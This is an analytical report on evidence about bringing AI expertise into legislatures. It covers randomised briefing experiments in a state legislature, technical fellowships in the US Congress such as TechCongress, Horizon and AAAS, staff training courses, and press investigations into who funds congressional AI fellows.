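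Veterans' bills are also an unusually easy subject. Nearly every bill was popular. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs a few years before, so members had few other sources of information. On an AI bill, legislators would receive a fellow's one-page report alongside material from companies, trade groups and advocates. Five points is best treated as an optimistic estimate for AI, except perhaps on narrow technical bills that nobody is lobbying about.

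### The second experiment and the popular bills

Zelizer repeated the experiment in the same legislature in 2016, with 81 members and 16 veterans' bills. This time he assigned 29 members to the staffer, 24 to an outside advocate and the rest to neither. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports that members cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer covered, compared with 16.3% in the control group.

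When the researchers compared members' responses to the same bill, they found an effect of 4.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 10. The raw difference was more than 10 points, twice as large as in the first experiment, but it was inflated because the random draw happened to give the staffer too many briefings on two bills that were popular anyway.

The *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (Zelizer, 2018) include a similar check that covers only members in shared offices and accounts for briefings to their officemates. The effect in that check is 16.7 points without adjustment and 4.4 points with it. *The Limits of Lobbying* describes the staffer's effect as an increase of over 60%, based on the unadjusted figures. The adjusted increase is closer to 25%.

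The second experiment's result is therefore consistent with the first's but wouldn't be convincing by itself. When Zelizer pooled the two experiments, using only members in shared offices, the briefings raised cosponsorship by a statistically significant 4.5 points.

### Do briefings spread?

Most members of this legislature shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends from the same party, and their assistants sat together in a common room. Zelizer, who had a desk in one of these rooms, noticed that the assistants talked all day, so if information from a briefing spread to anyone, it would probably be to an officemate.

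Briefings were assigned at random, so which legislators had a briefed officemate was also random. In the pooled data, having a briefed officemate raised a member's cosponsorship by 3.5 points. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, puts this at 80% of the direct effect, though the figure in the later interview is about 60%. When both officemates were briefed on the same bill, cosponsorship rose by 11.8 points, more than the two separate effects combined.

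The 80% figure is an average of two very different results. According to the supplementary materials, the estimated spread was 0.0 in the first experiment and 6.4 points in the second, which is larger than the effect of getting the briefing directly. It seems likely that information does spread between officemates, but the results are too inconsistent to plan a programme around eight extra supporters for every ten.

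The timing is easier to explain, because members apparently ask a colleague only when they need to take a position. Members who got a briefing began to sign up about a week later, while their officemates followed towards the end of the session. The spread to officemates also appeared almost entirely on bills that reached the floor (8.6 points, against 0.3 for bills that failed in committee).

Something similar happens in Congress. In the Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Christian Fong says that when a member joins a committee mid-term, colleagues who often cosponsor that member's bills then vote with the member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. These committee assignments weren't random, but their mid-term timing avoids many of the changes that follow an election. If other members take their lead from those who know a subject, a channel for AI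 can concentrate on a few committee members and their staff.

### Staffers, advocates and lobbyists

The 2016 experiment also compared two messengers, an advocate and a staffer, who presented the same policy information in face-to-face meetings. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many of the members, raised money for veterans and hosted a public access television show. The advocate met 22 of the 24 assigned members, and the staffer met 25 of 29.

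Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills that the advocate covered, compared with 16.3% in the control group. After adjustment, the advocate's effect was −1.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan legislative staff may have more credibility than outside advocates.

That is what the biased-expert model would predict, since members knew which side the advocate was on. The staffer's advantage is plausible, but the trial hasn't established it, even though one effect is close to zero and the other is positive. The adjusted gap between the staffer and the advocate is 5.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 13 points if we treat the two estimates as independent.

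The study also had only one person in each role. The staffer may have been better at explaining bills, or the advocate may have talked too much about the cause. To separate the effect of the role from that of the person, a trial would need several staffers and several advocates, or one person introduced to half the members as a caucus staffer and to the other half as an advocate.

Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments with professional lobbyists in a northern state, where the legislature works all year and has plenty of staff. In 2016 and 2017, a private college's lobbyist emailed members about student aid and building grants and asked them to tweet their support. Some members also received a one-page research report with the request. In 2018, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed some members about student aid, while the control group heard nothing from the president.

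None of the three had a detectable effect. In 2016, 1.4% of members who got the report tweeted support (about three members), compared with 2.9% of those who didn't get it (about six). In 2018 nobody in either group tweeted. These trials rule out a large effect on tweets, but they provide little evidence on whether lobbyists are less credible than staff, because they used email instead of meetings and measured tweets instead of signatures.

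Camp and colleagues also summarise two experiments by others. In one, lobbying a legislator's staffer increased the legislator's public support, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner. In the other, phone calls from an interest group had no effect on state legislators, while calls from constituents may have had an effect. So personal relationships can matter more than the information, which is worrying for AI because companies can spend far more than universities on building those relationships.

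| Trial | Messenger | Contact | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff, 2021 | AI think tank | One email | Clicks, webinar registration and attendance | 28% more with expert information, 34% more with a story |
| SCOPE, 2020–21 | University researchers | Up to 75 emails | COVID-19 posts with research language | 24% more |
| Zelizer, 2015 | Caucus staffer | One meeting on four bills | Cosponsorship | 5.4 points higher; 5.0 adjusted |
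| Camp and colleagues, 2016 | Caucus staffer | One meeting on four bills | Cosponsorship | 10.4 points higher; 4.0 adjusted (not significant) |
| Camp and colleagues, 2016 | Citizen advocate | One meeting on four bills | Cosponsorship | 2.8 points lower; 1.2 lower adjusted (not significant) |
| Camp and colleagues, 2016 and 2017 | College lobbyist | Emails, plus a letter in 2017 | Supportive tweets | About 1 point lower each time (not significant) |
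| Camp and colleagues, 2018 | Trade association president | Email | Supportive tweets | None in either group |

These trials give modest support to placing expertise inside the legislature. The only messenger who clearly changed members' positions on bills worked for a bipartisan group of legislators, told members the group had endorsed none of the bills, and met them in person. Any of these features could explain the result. An AI fellow could copy all three, but a fellow in one member's office would struggle to be seen as bipartisan, because colleagues will reasonably assume that the fellow shares that member's aims. A post with a bipartisan caucus or a science office would suit this kind of briefing better.

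Some further evidence suggests that a permanent body helps. After the southern legislature closed its joint veterans committee, the share of veterans' bills that the typical House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%, and there was no similar fall for other bills. Other things may have changed in those years, but the committee closed as part of a wider reorganisation, not because members had lost interest in veterans.

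### Better law is harder to count

None of these trials could show whether contact with experts changes which laws pass. Zelizer briefed some members on every bill, choosing different members for different bills, so there were no unbriefed bills for comparison. Nine of the 16 bills in the 2016 experiment became law, but we can't tell whether any of them would have failed without the briefings. A member's signature on a bill may also do very little to help it pass. The scholarship bill for trainee officers was popular but still failed, probably because of its cost.

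More support for a bill isn't always an improvement. A briefing might explain the purpose of a bill on AI testing but miss its "no significant increase" loophole, which rewards companies for testing very few people. That briefing might well attract cosponsors and so count as a success by the usual measure, while a better briefing would make members hesitate and count as a failure.

The trials also took place late in the legislative process. Zelizer's briefings covered bills that sponsors had already introduced, and Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, during drafting. Technical researchers probably have the most to offer then too, because they can change a definition before anyone has publicly committed to it.

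A trial on AI could use the flawed veterans' bill as its model. Before the briefings began, independent engineers from several kinds of employer would rate whether the definitions and tests in a set of AI bills could work. A staffer would then brief randomly chosen members on randomly chosen bills, without recommending a vote. If the briefings improve judgement, support should rise for the sound bills and fall for the flawed ones. With as many members and bills as Zelizer's first experiment, and with half the bills sound and half flawed, the trial could reliably detect a gap of about 10 points between the briefings' effects on support for the two kinds of bill. In Zelizer's experiment, the gap between the one flawed bill and the rest was about 20 points.

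## Programme records of technical fellowships in the US Congress

Zelizer's briefings came from one outsider who worked inside a state legislature for a session. Several programmes place outsiders in the US Congress for around a year, and most of the evidence on their results comes from the programmes' own records. The three that matter most for AI are TechCongress, the Horizon Fellowship and the fellowships run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Horizon places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. AAAS has run fellowships for scientists and engineers since 1973, and in 2023 it sent Congress a cohort of six people to work on AI.

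### From application to exit

TechCongress describes its process in the most detail. Applicants write two essays and a technology policy memo. Reviewers score these without seeing names, looking for motivation, qualifications and skill at explaining technology, according to TechCongress' *Selection Timeline*. Interviews of 20 and 45 minutes follow, and then reference checks. Applicants must have worked with technology or technology policy, but they don't need a research record or a technical degree, according to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*.

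Fellows then spend three weeks learning how Congress works. In January 2026, they learned to write memos and plan hearings, toured the Congressional Research Service and heard from former fellows (TechCongress, 2026). The programme then emails the fellows' biographies to offices, which interview and choose fellows much as they would staff. A fellow with several offers can choose between them.

AAAS fellows can go through this stage quickly. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, describes a panel interview on 15 August 2023, a job offer three days later and a flight to Washington on 30 August. Wagstaff also reports about 90 openings for 36 AAAS congressional fellows, so many offices that want a fellow don't get one. TechCongress says in its guidance for applicants that no fellow has ever failed to find a placement, but it wrote this when it had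 placed 95 people. In 2026, 16 fellows began orientation, but the list of placements has 15 names.

TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* assures offices that the supervising aide doesn't have to check in with the programme once a fellow has started work. This helps keep whoever pays the stipend out of the office's business, but it also means the programme probably learns about a fellow's work mostly from the fellow.

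Fellows mostly read bills, brief staff, prepare hearings and meet people, which may disappoint a researcher who expects a year of careful technical analysis. Ryan Nesselrodt, a physicist who spent a year with Representative John Garamendi, had one or two meetings on a light day and 10 or 11 on a busy one, according to APS News' *Applying physics to national security on Capitol Hill* (2026). AGU, a society of earth and space scientists that sponsors its own congressional fellow, lists answering constituents' mail among the duties.

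Fellows must follow the same ethics rules as congressional staff, including limits on gifts and on payment for speeches and articles. TechCongress also makes them sign a statement that they have no disqualifying conflict of interest. The statement covers past, present and future activities and the finances of a partner or dependants. A researcher who holds shares in an AI company, or whose old employer has promised to take them back, could find it hard to sign.

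The host office can't add to the stipend or use a fellow to replace a regular employee. TechCongress therefore won't place fellows in the same office two years in a row. An office that has come to rely on its fellow must hire that person, find another programme or go without a fellow.

The fellowships are also short. An early-career TechCongress fellow serves from January to October, which leaves about eight months after orientation and matching, and many bills take longer than that to write and introduce, let alone pass. Halfway through, the programme brings the cohort together to discuss the job search, and it later offers sessions with a career coach.

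### Three programmes compared

| | TechCongress | Horizon Fellowship | AAAS fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 15 placed in 2026 | More than 100 fellows and alumni in total | 148 in 2025–26, including six in the AI cohort |
| Length | 10 months (early-career) or 12 months (mid-career) | 6 months (junior) or 12 months, with possible renewal | 12 months |
| Annual rate of pay | $73,500 or $96,750 in 2026; $78,000 or $100,600 in 2027 | $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000 in 2027, plus $17,000 for benefits | $88,992 in 2026–27 at one partner society |
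| Background | Two to six years' experience, or at least eight, with technology or a related field | Knowledge of an emerging technology; no policy experience needed | A doctorate, or a master's degree in engineering and long experience |
| Share in Congress | All | One of three tracks; junior fellows go only to think tanks | 26% |

The pay gap between TechCongress and Horizon is larger than it looks because the programmes define seniority differently. For 2027, a TechCongress fellow with four years' experience would earn at a rate of $78,000, according to TechCongress (2026). The same person would typically qualify for Horizon's middle level, at $130,000, under the terms in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Both programmes pay less than AI companies do.

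AAAS had 102 fellows in the executive branch, 38 in Congress and eight elsewhere in 2025–26, according to its *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Six of the 38 came from the AI cohort. Partner societies sponsor some of the congressional fellows, so the stipend in the table is from one of them, the American Physical Society, as listed in University of Illinois' *Now Open*.

Horizon's totals are also a poor measure of its placements in Congress, because its fellows can go to agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, an article critical of the programme's funding, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That count probably leaves out the newest cohorts.

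More than 230 people competed for the six places in the 2025–26 AI cohort, Wood (2025) reports for the University of Texas at San Antonio. Some were presumably unsuitable, but with that many applicants and more office openings than fellows, a shortage of paid places looks like a bigger constraint than a shortage of willing scientists or offices. AAAS has since made the cohort a regular track that applicants for 2026–27 could enter directly, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025).

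More fellowship places would be cheap compared with lobbying. At the published rates, stipends for TechCongress' 15 fellows in 2026 cost about $1.2 million, before benefits and overheads. That is less than 1% of what Washington lobbyists earned from AI-related work in 2025.

### How many fellows are AI researchers

Very few fellows come straight from AI research. TechCongress' *january 2026 congressional innovation fellows* has short biographies of the 16 people who began that year, and none of them clearly describes a current job in AI research. About five come close:

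- Alexander Koch built news analysis tools from large language models at Dartmouth's business school.
- Yalini Prabhakaran led work on responsible AI at GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company.
- Indri Adisoemarta is a data scientist whose expertise includes the transparency of AI models.
- La Chiara Landrum and Chris Pisani are doctoral students in computing fields, and Pisani specialises partly in AI.

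The rest include a cryptographer, a weapons analyst, a consultant and several software and product specialists. Biographies this short could easily omit some research, but probably not a research career.

The AAAS cohorts have closer ties to research. Wagstaff had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, working on machine learning for space exploration. The other five members of the 2023–24 AI cohort had backgrounds at places including Stanford, Google, Meta, a research centre on AI governance and a federal institute that studies deafness. Perhaps three of the six were technical AI researchers. The 2025–26 cohort had at least one, Guenevere Chen, an engineering professor in San Antonio who works on protecting AI systems from cyberattacks.

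TechCongress and the AAAS AI cohort together had 21 people in Congress for much of 2026. Between one and about ten of them were active AI researchers. Horizon's fellows would add to both numbers.

Whether that is too few depends on the task. A good software engineer can help an office with most questions about data privacy, and can tell when a company's explanation makes no sense. But a product manager may miss a loophole like "no significant increase" in a bill on AI testing, which someone who has run such tests will notice.

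TechCongress has been moving further from research in its recruitment. Khan (2026) explains in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that the programme first looked for people with scientific or technical degrees or experience, and later took journalists, geneticists and economists because technology policy had spread into areas like housing and health. Congressional offices were eager to have them. A funder who wants AI researchers in Congress will have to ask for them specifically, as AAAS did.

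The placements dilute the technical expertise further. Of the 15 fellows on TechCongress' 2026 list, nine have AI in their stated portfolio. Ten work in personal offices, although committee staff have more influence over the text of bills. Landrum, one of the doctoral students, is helping the House Appropriations Committee track its proceedings more efficiently, which may be valuable to the committee but does little to bring AI research into lawmaking.

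### Two fellows' years

Wagstaff spent 2023–24 in Senator Mark Kelly's office, analysing bills on AI, NASA, commercial space and aviation. Wagstaff also met companies, constituents and federal agencies to learn what they wanted, and trained the office's staff to use AI.

The most visible product was the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write a national strategy on AI literacy and run a public campaign, in several languages, about what AI can and can't do. Wagstaff drew up a list of possible bills, Kelly gave feedback and set priorities, and a team developed the ideas. Kelly, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the Act on 30 July 2024, 11 months after Wagstaff flew to Washington. A House version followed in September. In May 2025 the bill returned in a new Congress, combined with another on AI education. Wagstaff listed no later step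 in February 2026.

Wagstaff can fairly take credit for developing a proposal that Senator Kelly chose to introduce. It's harder to say what Kelly would have done without Wagstaff. Kelly's office probably wanted to introduce AI bills, since it wanted to host an AI specialist, and it might have found a different one. The bill also set no technical standard for AI systems, so it made limited use of a machine learning researcher's specialist knowledge.

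Wagstaff went back to a university, so the case is also useful for studying the return direction. Wagstaff advises the libraries at Oregon State University on AI, and the university has a centre that teaches students and staff about generative AI, the same subject as the bill. But Wagstaff has a degree in library science and had taught at the university since 2019, so the interest in AI literacy may well predate the fellowship.

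In a February 2026 talk at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Wagstaff urged the audience to answer the government's requests for comment, write one-page policy briefs and deliver them in person. This is good advice on how to reach lawmakers, and it came from someone engineers there had reason to trust. The talk didn't include any technical questions that Congress needs researchers to answer.

Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* reports that Victoria Houed applied to TechCongress in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. Houed worked on a bill to extend broadband to places with poor service and helped write a report on competition in digital markets. Houed's main lesson was that seniority, committee seats and leadership posts matter more in Congress than good ideas do.

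Houed then worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department, helped start a nonprofit that aims to make government more effective, and wrote a curriculum to help technologists understand policymaking. The curriculum and Wagstaff's talk both pass on knowledge of how Congress works, which may help researchers give more useful advice, but neither is evidence that researchers changed what they study.

### Where fellows go afterwards

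By December 2025, 35 of TechCongress' 130 fellows had become full-time congressional staff, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Five of them came from the 2025 cohort, including Connor Sandagata, who now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and permits for data centres. TechCongress estimates that about a third of all its alumni stay in government, a third go to civil society groups or think tanks, and a third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy.

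Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles. This is hard to compare with TechCongress' much lower figure because "policy" is a broad category that could include think tanks and some company jobs. Under the same definition, most of TechCongress' three groups would qualify too. AAAS has more than 4,000 alumni and describes their destinations only in general terms, saying that many stay in policy and others go to universities, companies or nonprofits.

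These records are better evidence about recruitment than about lawmaking. Kevin Kosar asked in Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it could hire the experts. The 35 staffers are a partial answer, since Congress hires some experts after an outside body has paid for a trial year. Kosar considers the fellowships broadly positive for much the same reason.

Fellows who never return to research can still help lawmakers get answers from researchers. They can state a lawmaker's need in a form that researchers can answer, and they can understand the answer. Those are two of the five steps a request must go through. If each step has a 70% chance of success, raising those two to 90% would increase the chance that all five succeed from about 17% to about 28%.

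That leaves the three middle steps: a researcher has to hear of the need, have a reason to work on it, and finish in time. A former fellow on a committee's staff can phone old colleagues, but those contacts become less useful as people change jobs and the technology changes. Alumni who return to industry in policy roles may well spend more time with their company's lobbyists than with its researchers.

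The programmes also don't ask fellows to tell researchers what lawmakers need. *The Congressional innovation Fellowship*, by TechCongress, lists the fellowship's goals as building capacity in Congress, training leaders who understand both government and technology, and keeping Congress up to date.

Chen's fellowship is a better test than most of whether lessons from Congress reach research. It was due to end on 31 August 2026 in Senator Amy Klobuchar's office, and early on Chen planned to bring its lessons back through new research projects, courses and certifications. The plan would count as a success if one of those projects answered a question that arose in Klobuchar's office. Programmes could easily ask every returning researcher, two years after the fellowship, for an example of research that answered a question from their congressional office, and publish how many can give one.

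### Teaching the staff who are already there

Other organisations teach existing staff about AI instead of placing researchers to work with them. The Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship trains mid-career conservative staff from Congress and the administration. The foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

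Stanford University's version takes three days. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 main sessions, most of them an hour long, on subjects from computer chips to health care. One hour covers making AI safe and robust. The organisers invited staff to share their own experience of AI policymaking, but speakers filled most of the timetable. Apart from questions and informal conversation, the only obvious times for staff to share that experience were two breakfast debriefs, which lasted 45 minutes in total.

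The R Street Institute, a think tank, offers a six-week course called the *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, which is open to staff from both parties and both chambers. Sessions are held on Thursday evenings and last two hours, including a reception, so the course totals at most 12 hours. The institute says the course presents AI policy "through a market-oriented lens".

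Training has advantages over placement. One course can serve many offices, and it teaches people who already understand procedure and have their boss's trust. It also avoids having an outside body pay for someone who drafts legislation. Even a little training can be useful, since an aide who has learned to ask how many people took part in a safety test may notice the "no significant increase" loophole without help.

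But that aide would still need a researcher to work out how large the test should be. Courses also go out of date quickly, and aides change jobs often. Training may be most useful for preparing staff to work with a fellow or a matching scheme, because an aide who knows the basics will ask better questions.

The host also chooses what to teach, whereas a fellow works on whatever the office needs. R Street is open about its perspective. Stanford's is less obvious, but its organisers argue in their welcome note that American leadership in AI depends on sustained investment in academic research, and such investment would benefit Stanford. Speakers at the 2026 boot camp included Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and John Hennessy, who chairs Google's parent company. Staff can learn a lot from such people but should also hear from their critics.

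The organisers' descriptions of the training schemes cover topics and speakers but include no measure of what staff did differently afterwards. In this respect, the schemes are no better documented than the fellowships.

### What the offices might have done anyway

TechCongress' *our impact* credits its fellows with helping to organise the Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and with "driving enactment" of a law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. Fellows do help to organise hearings, so the first claim is easy to believe, but the claim about the law is much stronger, and the document gives no evidence of what would have happened without the fellow.

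TechCongress makes more modest claims elsewhere. It tells applicants that fellows rarely get a bill passed during their term, and it defines success mainly by what the fellow learns. Khan calls the fellowship "essentially, a master's in Congress". The programme may be doing very well by that standard, but a fellow can learn a great deal without affecting any law.

Counting AI bills from host offices can give fellows too much credit. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing the most advanced AI models, as Transformer reports. Trahan's office was hosting a TechCongress fellow at the time, but the fellow's listed portfolio was consumer protection, with a focus on privacy. The placement record alone doesn't show whether the fellow helped with the draft, and the count would include it either way.

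Selection bias makes such counts even less reliable. Offices ask for fellows because they already want to work on technology, and fellows look for offices that share their interests. Even if host offices introduced twice as many AI bills as other offices, the fellows might have caused none of the difference. The programmes' records include no comparison with similar offices that had no fellow.

Offices that wanted a fellow but didn't get one could serve as a comparison group. If 90 offices want a fellow and 36 get one, the other 54 have shown the same interest, which makes them a much fairer comparison than Congress as a whole. The two groups would still differ, because fellows probably pick the more powerful or better-run offices. Assigning fellows by lottery would solve that problem, but fellows would have to give up some choice. AAAS could preserve some of that choice by letting each fellow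 name several acceptable offices and drawing one at random.

One year of such a lottery could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a 30-percentage-point difference in the share of offices that introduce a technically sound bill. Five years with similar numbers would lower the detectable difference to about 13 points. Independent experts would need to judge the bills without knowing which offices had a fellow, and the study should record any research that began with a question from an office in either group.

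## Press investigations into who pays for congressional AI fellows

Reporters have told the public more about who pays for AI fellows in Congress than the programmes themselves have. Two Politico articles in 2023 and a later one in the Washington Examiner started most of the dispute over this funding. Critics charge that funders choose people who share their views, that fellows work on matters that affect their funders, and that congressional offices come to depend on free labour. The reporters documented money and placements well but had much less evidence that either changed a law.

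### What the reporters found

In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that takes a data-driven approach to charity and includes many people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

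Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led AI legislation for the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board. Critics therefore suspected commercial motives as well as ideological ones. Moskovitz replied that any profit from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy.

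Two months later, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) examined the first AAAS cohort of six AI fellows. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35% of the cohort's funding. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, proposed the cohort to the head of AAAS over dinner in July. He then wrote to friends, many of whom ran those companies, to ask for money. Horizon added $150,000. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each also received an AAAS fellow.

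The Washington Examiner looked at export controls that limit sales of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee mentioned work "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, who hosted another Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips.

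No comparable investigation seems to have appeared in 2026. The debate has shifted to why Congress needs private money for AI fellows at all. Even Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, told Roll Call in February that technical expertise "needs to live in-house".

### What the House and Senate allow

Politico's October article stated that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, repeated the claim, as did the Washington Examiner two years later. The claim looks wrong for Congress. Both chambers ban private support for official work, and their ethics manuals permit fellowships as an educational exception to that ban, without citing the Act. The House manual discusses federal law on borrowed staff, but that law covers executive branch employees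 sent to committees and has no equivalent for members' personal offices. The Act may still cover Horizon's fellows in federal agencies.

The mistake matters because the exception comes with conditions. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) requires that a fellowship mainly benefit the fellow and not give special interests an undue advantage. Fellows may not do work that benefits their sponsor, directly or indirectly, except by broadening their own knowledge. In one of the manual's examples, a scientist on a drug company's payroll may join the Science Committee but may not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. Members can choose their fellows but can't raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices.

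These conditions are strict, but the House can do little to enforce them. According to the manual, House rules technically don't bind people who aren't House employees, so it recommends that offices ask fellows to agree to behave well. The House also had no public record of who paid its fellows when the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) looked for one.

The Senate has more detailed rules. The *Senate Ethics Manual* (2003), from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics, bars a fellow from working on issues related to a funder's interest if that funder, whether a single company, individual or industry, provides most of the fellow's funding. The rule still applies when the money goes through an umbrella body, because the committee considers every original source of the money. The supervising senator decides whether a fellowship is mainly educational and is responsible for preventing conflicts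 of interest.

Senators must also report who pays a fellow and how much, using the committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025). They file it near the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end, and the public can read it. According to the committee's *U.S. Senate Code of Official Conduct Training* (2026), fellows paid at a rate of $151,661 or more must also disclose their personal finances. At the rates advertised for 2027, this requirement would cover Horizon's most senior fellows but no TechCongress fellows.

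It is unclear how these rules apply to the AI programmes. Five companies paid 35% of the AAAS cohort's costs, which is less than half, so the outright bar may not apply. But the manual also tells offices to avoid the appearance of a conflict, and it says a sponsor who pays only part of a professor's fellowship can still limit what the professor works on.

Horizon's case depends on how much of its money comes from one couple. Good Ventures, another Moskovitz and Tuna organisation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023) reports that Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Horizon had other donors, but its director, Remco Zwetsloot, didn't tell Politico what share of its money came from Open Philanthropy. Millions more came through the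 Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy individuals. A Senate office can't consider every source of a fellow's pay if it can't identify the original donors.

### How well offices follow the rules

Senate offices often failed to file the forms properly, at least before the AI programmes began. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* examined 442 reports filed between April 2016 and July 2018 and found that about 14% left out who was paying. Only half of the 26 AAAS fellows in the Senate in 2017–18 had filed both required forms. Some fellows named AAAS as their sponsor when a partner society was paying them.

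POGO's figures for earlier years are less reliable. Its first investigation, in 2016, found that about 27% of forms did not list the source of pay, but its follow-up gives about 16% for the same period. Either figure is too high for a form that exists mainly to identify the funder. Nobody seems to have repeated the count for AI fellows, though a journalist with a list of placements could easily do so.

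### Do funders choose people who agree with them?

The best evidence for this charge is the wording of the programme's advertisements. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications from people with an interest, experience or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. Politico found a version from August 2022 that said the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. That version also said the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's later page left out the line about shared interests.

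Zwetsloot denies that Horizon screens applicants for belief in long-term risks. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it took no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were running the programme as Open Philanthropy's consultants. In the 2021 advertisement, Open Philanthropy invited applications in its own name and planned to pay some fellows directly, so it was directly involved in the programme. But the consultants could still have made the decisions about fellows.

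A programme can also end up with like-minded fellows without screening applicants for their views. Suppose 20% of qualified technologists worry mainly about long-term risks, and an advertisement that mentions those risks makes them four times as likely to apply as the rest. They would then make up half the applicants, and about half the fellows chosen by a neutral panel would share the funder's main concern.

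Horizon's fellows seem to disagree with each other. A source close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some are sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments or heavy regulation. This disagreement rules out a strict test of belief for fellows, but it doesn't show how common each view is. An anonymous survey of fellows and unsuccessful finalists would do more to settle the matter than further denials.

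The case against the AAAS cohort is weaker on this point. AAAS says no company could influence who became a fellow or where they went, and none of the reporting contradicts this. The companies' influence came earlier, when Mundie persuaded AAAS to run an AI cohort.

### Do fellows work on matters that affect their funders?

An AI fellow in an office that is writing AI bills will inevitably deal with questions that matter to AI companies and to a grant-maker concerned about AI. POGO's Tim Stretton compared the funding of the AAAS cohort to banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. It is harder to tell whether the funding changed the fellows' work.

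The dispute over licensing shows how hard it can be to identify a funder's interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that licences would protect established companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Levine replied that rules on the most advanced models would burden those companies and help smaller ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June. A fellow who favoured licences might therefore have been helping Anthropic, opposing its co-founder's public position, or both. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow worked on the plan.

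The evidence on the GAIN AI Act has a similar gap. Banks' office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked about the fellow's role, and national security hawks have their own reasons to support export controls. Early drafts and emails could show whether the fellow proposed the bill, improved its wording or had nothing to do with it.

The AAAS cohort's best-documented work is Wagstaff's AI literacy bill. The bill's public campaign might benefit the companies that sell AI, but nothing suggests that they asked for it.

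A stronger example comes from outside AI. POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* reports that the contractor running Oak Ridge National Laboratory had at least one fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office every year from 2006. In 2015, Alexander led a successful effort to exempt the national laboratories from a law that tightened oversight of federal spending on information technology. The contractor was paying its fellow $168,000 a year at the time, and the fellow's online profile mentioned co-writing legislation on science and energy. But Alexander represented Tennessee, where the laboratory is, so he would have had good reason to help it anyway.

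### Did attention move away from present harms?

Critics of Horizon worry about Congress's agenda as much as about individual bills. Raji feared that talk of existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might give AI its attention only once. If so, a well-funded group could do harm by directing that attention to the wrong subject, even if everything it said was true.

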